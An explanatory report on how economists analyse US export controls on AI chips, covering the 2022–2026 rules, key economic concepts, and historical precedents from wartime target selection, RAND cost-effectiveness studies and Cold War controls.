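# Economic methods for analysing export controls on AI chips and technology

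## What is controlled, and the economic terms needed

Export controls are legal rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a government licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips, chiefly to limit what China can obtain. In June 2026 it briefly extended them to AI models. Economists analyse these controls with methods they first developed for tariffs, sanctions and industrial policy. They try to estimate how much computing power ("compute") a rule keeps from the restricted country, what it costs sellers and buyers, and how quickly that country finds substitutes. These estimates require knowing which product a rule covers, at which stage of production, and from what date.

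### From chip design to rented computing

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally designed to draw images on a screen. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the thousands of small cores in a GPU can each work on a different part of the table. A chip's performance also depends on how fast data reaches the cores, because a core that is waiting for data does nothing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of the memory beside the processor took more than three years to double.

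Production starts with design, where the American company Nvidia dominates. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AMD, also American, sells competing GPUs, Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei leads the Chinese designers. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints its designs onto silicon wafers, as it does for nearly every other designer of leading AI chips outside China. TSMC depends on a handful of toolmakers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply much of the other equipment. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines and uses older machines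 instead.

The finished processor still needs high-bandwidth memory, a vertical stack of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base, and TSMC does most of this work too. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the packages into servers, as do Dell and Supermicro in the United States. The chain ends with cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which buy servers and rent out time on them.

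A single chip may therefore combine an American design, Korean memory and Taiwanese manufacture, sit in a Malaysian data centre, and run computations for a customer in Shanghai. Customs statistics record where the chip is shipped but not who uses it remotely. Because the stages are spread across countries, governments can also intervene at several points. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools, which gives it a legal basis for restricting sales from Taiwan to China.

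### The legal tools

The basic instrument is a performance threshold, above which a chip is controlled. US rules use a measure called "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Designers can make chips that stay just under a fixed threshold, and Nvidia has done this for China more than once. A fixed threshold also becomes more restrictive as the best chips improve, because the chips it permits fall further behind them. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip at the frontier today will have half the speed of the frontier chip in about seventeen months.

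Some controls restrict sales to named firms, whatever the chip's speed. The best-known list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, has included Huawei since 2019. A firm can get round a listing by buying through a subsidiary or an intermediary, so the government has to keep adding names.

When a rule requires a licence, its effect depends largely on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve, which in practice is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, they may approve or refuse, and the government can attach conditions, such as a cap on volume, a charge on each sale, or a requirement that the seller check who will use the product.

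Rules on remote access are the newest tool and legally the least settled. Export law developed around shipments, but a Chinese company that rents chips in another country does not import them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call cloud rental "a path of least resistance" for firms that cannot buy the hardware. They also describe how firms could split work among many small rentals to avoid a rule that applies only above a certain scale of use.

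### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence for chips that exceeded both a processing threshold of 4,800 and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that kept most of the processing power but exchanged data more slowly. On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that sellers could no longer avoid the rule by offering several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just below a lower threshold of 2,400 in the new rule.

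In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the "diffusion framework", a worldwide plan for controlling exports of AI chips. Close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to the chips, most other countries would have faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained shut out. The plan would also have controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most compute-intensive closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies would have had to comply.

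In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, and it extended the requirement to any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the much faster H200, and the bureau put this into law with a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000, a line that, as the legal publisher JD Supra explains, admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score far above it. According to Tang and Tran, an applicant must certify that:

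- total shipments to China will not exceed 50 per cent of shipments of the equivalent product to users in the United States;
- the sales will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American users;
- the seller has screened the buyer and will prevent unauthorised remote use by third parties.

The second of these conditions addresses displacement, economists' concern that selling a chip to one customer may leave one fewer for another. The 25 per cent charge comes from a presidential proclamation of 14 January, not from the licensing rule. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the proclamation places a tariff on certain chips that enter the United States but are not for use there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a direct shipment to China would avoid the tariff. Two features of the licensing rule close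 that route. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and, as the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out, applications to export the same chips from abroad still meet a presumption of denial. Sending the chips through the United States also helps the government constitutionally, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports but permits them on imports. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change of policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

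Few H200s had reached China by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. Sales then rose. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no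 reason for the halt, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia disclosed its revenue, not the number of chips sold. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would correspond to about 80,000 H200s. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would have allowed just under a million, so by this rough calculation, sales in that quarter were less than a tenth of the allowance.

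Controls on models began in June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. The government restored access 18 days later. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) note in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that the measure stopped sales everywhere, whereas a chip control stops them only in the restricted country.

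China published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. They list 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters, but exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the United States issued a rule on rented compute on 16 November, the day before Nvidia disclosed the halt. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are.

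Congress has not yet written any of this into statute. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would place cloud computing under export-control law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three more chip measures and had yet to go to a House vote. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that one measure would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and the third, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council under President Biden, says in the article that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department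 require licences for remote access.

### Economic terms

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the control, and the control's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. Analysts argue about the counterfactual in cases like Nvidia's H200 because Beijing might have limited purchases to protect Huawei even if Washington had never restricted the chip. In that case, the sales Nvidia lost to US rules would be smaller than those it would have made in an open market.

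The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities bought, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If Nvidia's chips become 10 per cent more expensive relative to Huawei's, and Chinese companies respond by cutting their ratio of Nvidia to Huawei chips by 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity this low means buyers have no good alternative, so a control hurts them badly. At an elasticity of 3, they would cut the ratio by 30 per cent and lose much less. The elasticity usually rises over time, because engineers can rewrite software and factories can expand.

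Scarcity rent is the gap between what a buyer would pay for a restricted good and what it costs to supply. Suppose a Chinese cloud company would pay $50,000 for a chip that costs $15,000 to make and deliver. The rent is $35,000, and who gets it depends on how the rule is designed. Nvidia can collect most of it under a licence, the US Treasury takes a share if there is a charge, and smugglers get much of it under a weakly enforced ban.

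An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. When Nvidia sells chips to a company whose models later help a foreign army, the price reflects the chips' value to the buyer and seller but not the harm to everyone else. Economists call this a security externality, and it is the standard economic justification for interfering with the sale. Whether the externality is harmful or beneficial can be disputed in particular cases. Kessler defended the H200 rule by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which amounts to claiming that the externality is partly a benefit.

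Because chips differ greatly in speed, a simple count is a poor measure of computing power, and analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of one H100. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
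|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 2.3 | about 180 | about 8 |

A shipment of 100,000 H20s therefore counts as 15,000 H100e. The unit is convenient, but it ignores memory. The H200 counts the same as the H100 despite having three-quarters more memory, and the H20 counts as 0.15 although it moves data to and from memory faster than the H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip must reread the model's weights from memory at every step, so an H20 is worth a good deal more for this work than 0.15 H100e. The unit also ignores software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Tang and Tran report that the H200 still has more mature software than Huawei's Ascend chips and better networking for large clusters. Adding Nvidia and Huawei chips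 together in H100e therefore tends to overstate what the Huawei chips can deliver.

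## Economists in security policy, from wartime to chip controls

How much a chip control hurts depends on how easily buyers can switch, and economists who advised governments in earlier conflicts faced the same question about grain, ball bearings, aviation fuel and computers. *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo, 2008) describes how American economists estimated enemy casualties, helped choose bombing targets and prepared for the peace settlement. The armed forces found them useful enough to keep employing them after the war. When their advice failed, a common reason was that they, or the officers they advised, underestimated how much a determined government can repair, ration and substitute.

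### Trade as leverage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman, an economist who had left Germany in 1933, argued that the Nazi government had gained power over its smaller neighbours through ordinary trade because they needed the trade more than Germany did. By the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied a very small share of Germany's imports. Both countries gained from the trade, but if it stopped, Bulgaria would have to find new buyers for most of its exports, while Germany would lose little. The threat of stopping it gave Germany leverage, which was greater the more Bulgaria gained from the trade and the harder the trade was to replace.

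Hirschman also wanted a single number for how far a country depended on a few partners. He squared each partner's percentage share, added up the squares and took the square root. Suppose a small country sells 60 per cent of its exports to one partner and 10 per cent to each of four others. The squares add up to 3,600 + 4 × 100 = 4,000, and the square root is about 63. If it sold 20 per cent to each of the five, the sum would be 2,000 and the index about 45. A country with a single customer scores 100. Squaring gives the largest partner extra weight, so a country can lower its score considerably by selling less to that partner and more to others. If the first country moved 10 points of its exports from the dominant buyer to a new sixth one, its index would fall from 63 to 55.

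The index does not measure how easily a country could replace a lost trading partner. Two countries can both score 63 even if one sells wheat, which it could sell elsewhere at the world price, and the other sells a crop that only Germany wants. Modern measures of dependence therefore add an elasticity of substitution.

Hirschman recommended taking the power to interrupt trade away from national governments and giving it to an international authority. Governments never did this, but in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) see a weaker version of the idea in the World Trade Organization and the other post-war institutions, through which the United States promised not to exploit its position too aggressively.

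Hirschman's index had more influence than his recommendation, though under somebody else's name. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) describes how Orris Herfindahl reinvented the index in 1950, without the square root, to study the American steel industry. Another economist, Gideon Rosenbluth, credited Herfindahl with it in 1955 and publicly regretted the mistake six years later. Competition authorities now use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to judge mergers. According to Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, Hirschman's book had become a founding text for political scientists by the 1970s, while economists kept using the index but lost sight of its connection with national power.

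### Choosing what to bomb

In September 1942 a few American economists arrived in London to advise the US air forces on which German industries to attack. Most came from the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, and their group was called the Enemy Objectives Unit. Walt Rostow, one of the first to arrive, later wrote that the United States had committed itself to precision bombing without working out how to choose targets. According to Rostow's *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, fifteen professionals served in the unit over its 32 months.

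They began with single factories. For each German plant they studied, they visited a British one that used the same process and asked its manager which sections mattered most and would take longest to repair. They then compared whole industries, asking how much output an attack would remove, how soon the loss would reach the front, how long it would last and how it would affect German forces in the field. Two of their terms are still useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* explains that "depth" meant the time before the enemy ran short of tanks or fighters. "Cushion" was the slack that could absorb a loss, such as stocks, spare capacity or civilian output that the government could divert to the army.

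In April 1943 the unit estimated depth from the rate at which the German forces used up each weapon. Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, reproduces the figures:

| Weapon | Front-line strength | Monthly production | Monthly losses | Strength ÷ losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 550 | 4 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
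| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

The last column shows how long losses would take to use up the whole force if production stopped. Halving the fighter force would take half of three months, plus the time the Germans could draw on stocks and goods already on their way. The unit put the total at five months or more for fighters and nine for tanks. On these figures, attacking submarine yards made little sense because the existing fleet would last for years, and the unit preferred that the navy sink submarines at sea. The same arithmetic applies to AI chips, since a ban on new sales stops the inflow but leaves the chips already in Chinese data centres running, and those wear out over years.

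The unit recommended attacking ball bearings, which go into almost every machine with moving parts. About half of German output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry that examined German factory records and questioned managers, reports in *Strategic Bombing Surveys* that the first raid, in August 1943, cut production there to 35 per cent of its earlier level by September. The Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers in the second raid, in October, and did not return for four months. During that time the Germans dispersed the industry, drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. Machine tools had survived much better than the buildings. The inquiry found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

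Bad economics was only partly to blame. The unit's doctrine required persistent attack, which the air force could not sustain without long-range fighter escorts. The planners also expected the Germans to protect fighter production from any bearing shortage. Still, output at the main centre fell by two-thirds without measurable harm to the war effort, so Germany must have been far better able to absorb a shortage than the planners had assumed.

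John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist on the inquiry's staff, recalled similar cases in an account reprinted in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024). Hamburg's shipyards found it easier to hire workers after the great raids on the city, because the raids had destroyed the banks, shops and restaurants where people used to work. Aircraft output rose in the months after the Allies had bombed every known aircraft factory.

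Oil was different. In February 1944 the unit calculated that 23 synthetic-fuel plants and 31 refineries supplied over 90 per cent of the Axis's refined and synthetic oil, and that stocks would last only a few months. General Eisenhower at first preferred to bomb railway yards because an oil campaign might take effect too late for the Normandy landings, but attacks on the synthetic plants began in May. Their aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and the shortage meant that German pilots went into combat with less and less training.

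The Germans tried as hard to save oil as they had to save bearings, and put as many as 350,000 men on repairs and new underground plants. But a synthetic-fuel plant was too large and complex to break up and hide, aircraft had no substitute fuel, and this time the bombers kept coming back. The biggest plant, Leuna, was usually running again within days or weeks, so it took 22 attacks to hold it to an average of 9 per cent of capacity. It is harder to say how much of the success belongs to the economists. Rostow warned against exaggerating their share, because better fighters, British intelligence and several accidents of timing also contributed.

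### Shortage and substitution

The belief that a modern economy will collapse if it loses one vital supply is older than bombing. Harrison (2023) describes how Ivan Bloch, a Russian banker, calculated in 1899 that if war interrupted trade, France would be short of one month's food in the first year and Germany two months', while England would run out after three months. Bloch expected famine to end the fighting.

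Britain endured submarine campaigns in both world wars without starving. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained why in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a history of British food supply in those wars and the Napoleonic Wars. Olson argued that people need food, but not any particular food from any particular place. British farmers ploughed up pasture because an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds many more people than an acre of grass for cattle. Millers turned more of each grain into flour. The government rationed scarce goods and gave cargo space to wheat ahead of animal feed. These measures made meals worse and diverted land and labour from other uses, but the country went on fighting.

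Lecture slides from the University of Warwick draw a stronger conclusion from Olson, that no good is strategic in itself because all goods are equally valuable at the margin. A country that spends sensibly gets the same benefit from its last pound spent on wheat as from its last pound spent on steel, so losing a little of either hurts about equally. This reasoning holds for small losses but does not cover a cut of 90 per cent, which is why it fits ball bearings better than oil. The slides also attribute the resilience of economies under attack to nationalism, which makes people put up with hardship they would not accept in peacetime.

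Germany's experience in the First World War is less encouraging for the defender, although economic historians attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the Allied blockade. Most of the fall came from a collapse in German farming after the army took too many men and horses. The defence also gives way eventually if the attacker can wait long enough. Harrison and Voth compared Britain and Germany in the Second World War and concluded that the German economy eventually broke down, but only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than planned.

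Planners repeatedly underestimated substitution, especially when the other side had time to reorganise. Some economists did so again in 2022, when they predicted that losing Russian gas would shrink German output by as much as 12 per cent (Mohr and Trebesch 2025, *Geoeconomics*). Oil in 1944 was an exception because it had few substitutes, stocks were low, and its plants were hard to move and under constant attack. Anyone who claims that a chip or a chipmaking machine is a chokepoint needs to show that it resembles oil in these respects and that the government will keep enforcing the control.

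### Cost-effectiveness at RAND

After the war many of these methods moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Two of its economists, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, set them out in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). They treated defence as a problem of allocation. An analyst can fix the budget and look for the most security it will buy, or fix the level of security and look for the cheapest way to reach it. In both cases, money should shift between programmes until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of security. For example, if a customs service finds that another $1 million would stop 500 smuggled chips when spent on inspectors but 800 when spent on tracking technology, it should move money from inspectors to tracking until the two figures are equal.

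RAND's best-known application came earlier, in 1954, when the Air Force wanted to know where to base its bombers for the years 1956 to 1961. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues measured how far each possible base was from the targets, from good entry points into Soviet air defences, from its source of supplies, and from the places where the Soviet Union could launch an attack on it. Bases close to the Soviet Union saved money on refuelling because the bombers had less far to fly, but they were also easy to hit. Once the team counted the bombers that a surprise attack would destroy on the ground, these bases became an expensive way to reach a target. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force largely did so, though no war ever tested the choice.

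The basing study improved on wartime target planning by including the opponent's response in its calculations from the start, which matters for export controls. The case for bombing Schweinfurt had rested on a guess about what the Germans would do next.

Cost-effectiveness analysis became official practice in 1961, when Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, put Hitch in charge of the Pentagon's budget. It works best when people agree on what they are trying to produce. Targets destroyed per dollar was a usable measure for bombers. People do not agree on what chip controls should achieve. An official who wants fewer chips in China may rank the options differently from one who wants American models to stay a year ahead.

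### The bill for Cold War controls

By the 1980s the United States had controlled exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for almost four decades, and American computer and electronics firms complained that they were losing business as a result. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, studied the issue under Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff. Its report, *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), included an estimate by the economist William Finan that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. A broader estimate, which included the effects of lost sales and research spending on the rest of the economy, was $17.1 billion.

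Only $1.4 billion of the $9.3 billion was lost trade with the Soviet bloc. Lost sales to other Western countries came to $5.9 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total. Buyers in friendly countries disliked waiting for American licences and asking permission to resell, so they bought from Japanese and European firms. The panel recommended a shorter list of controlled goods, an end to controls on products the Soviet Union could easily get elsewhere, and closer agreement among the Western governments in CoCom, the committee through which they coordinated their controls. Congress loosened some licensing rules in a trade act the following year.

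The $9.3 billion figure had obvious weaknesses. It depended heavily on reports from exporters, who had an incentive to blame licensing for lost contracts. The dollar was exceptionally strong in 1985, which would have reduced American exports under any rules. Lost sales also overstate lost national income, because at least some of the workers and machines go on to make something else. Counting every lost sale as a loss ignores this adjustment, much as the wartime planners had underrated how well an enemy would adjust. Finan's total added lost sales to lost profits, which are different quantities. No one put a value on the technology the Soviet Union had failed to get, so the figure alone could not show whether the controls were worth having.

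### Who studies chip controls now

For some decades after the 1970s, few leading economists worked on security policy. Mohr and Trebesch list John Maynard Keynes, Wassily Leontief, Thomas Schelling and John von Neumann among those who had once studied coercion, war finance or supply bottlenecks, and observe that the profession has often forgotten this side of their work. In the Macro Musings podcast interview *Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on Geoeconomics and its Policy Implications*, Maggiori suggests that the ideas were hard to model formally and so stayed at the margins of economics until better tools arrived. The field is now called geoeconomics and has regular meetings. The Kiel Institute in Germany launched an annual conference with the Centre for Economic Policy Research in 2022, and the US National Bureau of Economic Research added a summer session in 2024.

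University economists are only one of the groups that analyse chip controls, and the groups see very different data.

| Group | Data it can use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| University economists | Trade and input-output tables, company earnings calls | Universities, public research grants |
| Central bank staff | The same, plus confidential reports from banks | The central bank's own income |
| Export-control officials | Licence applications and refusals, compulsory industry surveys | Taxpayers |
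| Think tanks | Mainly public documents and interviews | Foundations, companies, governments |
| Compute-data researchers | Company disclosures, satellite images, industry contacts | Philanthropists, subscribers, research clients |
| Chip and AI companies | Their own prices, orders and customers | Investors and customers |

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, who teach at Yale, Stanford and Columbia, lead the most prominent academic group. With the economist Antonio Coppola, they used open-weight language models to identify which governments pressured which firms, by what means, and how the firms reacted, in roughly 785,000 earnings calls and analyst reports. Maggiori reports that when these texts mentioned export controls, the United States was imposing them 63 per cent of the time and China was the target 64 per cent of the time. Chinese firms responded to semiconductor controls by doing more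 domestic research, and Western firms mostly said they had cut their sales to China, as the US government wanted.

Unlike trade statistics, earnings calls can reveal threats that governments have not yet carried out. But executives want to impress investors on these calls and may find it convenient to blame export controls for a bad quarter. They also rarely give the number of chips. More broadly, Clayton and colleagues conclude that most economic threats are weak and most industries are not strategic, because the country making the threat controls too little of the supply or the target can find good substitutes.

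Central bank economists have produced some of the few direct studies of export controls. In a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors found that US controls disrupted supplies to Chinese firms, but that the American suppliers lost revenue, profits and market value. Mohr and Trebesch cite that report and add that research on export controls is still scarce, at least compared with the large literature on sanctions.

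Among those who analyse export controls, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security have the best data and publish the least. They know who has applied for a licence, for how many chips and for what declared use, and the bureau has long had an office that surveys American industry and judges whether foreign firms offer equivalent goods. The law keeps individual applications confidential. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the bureau's rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments, so it can issue a rule without first showing its reasoning to outside economists. The bureau's licence files would have allowed a much more exact answer about H200 exports than the one Kessler gave Congress in July.

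Think tanks fill part of the gap, and their conclusions depend a good deal on what they set out to assess. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from a centre that specialises in security, treats chip controls and American industrial policy as the two halves of a strategy to widen the gap in compute between the United States and China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, from a group that favours free markets, focuses on smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to American firms. Tang and Tran drew on a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology and judged the January 2026 rule by whether it was consistent with the government's stated aims. ICLE, a law-and-economics centre, declines to recommend a policy because the answer depends on forecasts about AI. It quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that China will win in the long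 term because of the restrictions "unless AI does something in the short-term".

Patel's firm sells its estimates of chip production to investors and companies. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes its estimates and relies largely on philanthropic money. Both count hardware, which makes controls look powerful because the counts reflect the chips China did not get but leave out what Chinese engineers did instead. AI and chip companies know more than either about prices and customers, but they have large stakes in the outcome. Nvidia has argued against tight controls on its products, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has argued for tighter ones.

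### Are economists missing from the debate?

Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government who was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that the design of chip controls suffers because economists are largely absent from it. Security analysts define the objectives and lawyers write the rules. Hwang would bring in four tools:

- Analysis of evasion would start from the scarcity rent, which is what pays the smuggler. Hwang argues that a 25 per cent charge hardly reduces the incentive when restricted buyers will pay several times the normal price.
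- Input-output models, which statistical agencies use to trace a shock from one industry to the next, would follow a chip restriction through cloud companies and model developers to the firms that use AI.
- Game theory would treat controls as a problem of cooperation, in which each ally gains by selling while the others bear the security cost.
- Measurement would come from "compute accounts", a counterpart to the national accounts, that record where computing capacity is, who buys it and what they use it for.

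Economists at universities and the New York Fed have studied export controls, so the claim that economists are absent is too strong for research, though it is closer to the truth for the drafting of rules. Two of the tools also need less new information than the others. An analyst can estimate the incentive to smuggle from a few black-market prices, and a game-theoretic model of allies can be useful with only a rough ranking of what each government wants.

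The most serious objection was to the input-output proposal. One reader replied that the data for a good model probably do not exist. Outsiders know very little about which companies, especially Chinese ones, rent which chips from which cloud providers, or how many. They also do not know the elasticities of substitution or how many chips smugglers move. Sales figures have improved, but they seldom identify the buyer. An input-output table records who buys how much from whom, and a model with guesses in most of its cells would give precise-looking answers that nobody could check. Hwang partly concedes the point in the fourth proposal, which is for governments to start collecting the data that the second one needs.

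Milton Friedman, who worked on weapons statistics during the Second World War, later said that economists had been useful chiefly because they were better than physical scientists at working with poor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Enemy Objectives Unit had only order-of-magnitude figures for German stocks and losses, but these were enough to rank oil above several other industries. With equally rough figures, a chip analyst might be able to rank memory, chipmaking machines and finished chips by how long China would take to replace each, but not to estimate the dollar cost of a control on any of them.

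Unlike a university economist, however, the unit could guide interrogations and the reading of aerial photographs to fill the gaps it found. Today only governments have comparable powers over cloud companies. The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute may help, because a data centre that must apply for a licence to serve Chinese customers will have to tell the Commerce Department who those customers are.

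## Stating the goal, the comparison and whose costs count

Even with better records of who rents chips, an analyst would still have to judge what the control is for, what would have happened without it, and whose gains and losses to count. Two competent analysts can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a control worked because they made these judgements differently.

### Four goals

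American officials often give several goals at once. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said the November 2026 rule on rented compute would help in "keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in AI. These goals are separate, because a country can keep its lead even if many chips get through. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a narrower purpose, to stop companies from using rented data centres to get round existing restrictions, but an analyst still has to ask what those restrictions were for.

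Denial means keeping a particular capability from the restricted country while the control lasts. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists weakening Chinese AI and supercomputing among the Biden administration's goals in October 2022. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later said the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", and it describes an industry confused about the goal. Raimondo's version is a pass-or-fail test, which the controls have probably failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released highly competitive models despite having less compute.

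If the goal is delay, the same evidence may count as success. The measure is how many months later the restricted country reaches a given capability, and what those months are worth. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a temporary advantage is worth only what it delivers for national security. Opinions differ enormously on how much it delivers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the central dispute is whether AI that builds its own successors will give the first country to have it a decisive lead. If it will, a six-month delay could matter more than anything else in the calculation, but the delay is worth far less if the effects arrive gradually.

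A government seeking leverage uses the control to get something else from the restricted country. Brookings (2024) distinguishes the chip controls from many past sanctions because the controls' designers wanted to hold back Chinese technology rather than change Chinese behaviour. Governments have bargained with other controls. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, as part of a trade truce in which China paused some of its own curbs on minerals. A year later China extended its pause for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

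If the goal was denial, the suspension was a step backwards because it reopened sales to those affiliates. It also secured a supply of minerals, which counts as a gain if the goal was leverage. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, warns (2025) that such bargains make national security look negotiable, and recommends that the government say which controls it will not negotiate over.

Leverage can also be a reason to sell. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that sales keep China dependent on American compute, a dependence Washington could exploit later. This strategy works only if China buys the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said China was rejecting the H200.

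The fourth goal is to keep scarce chips at home. The January 2026 rule's conditions on American orders, foundry capacity and total volume serve this goal. The measure is how many more chips American customers receive, or how much sooner they receive them. A ban achieves nothing on this measure if American customers were not waiting for chips, or if the factory cannot use the freed capacity to make chips they want.

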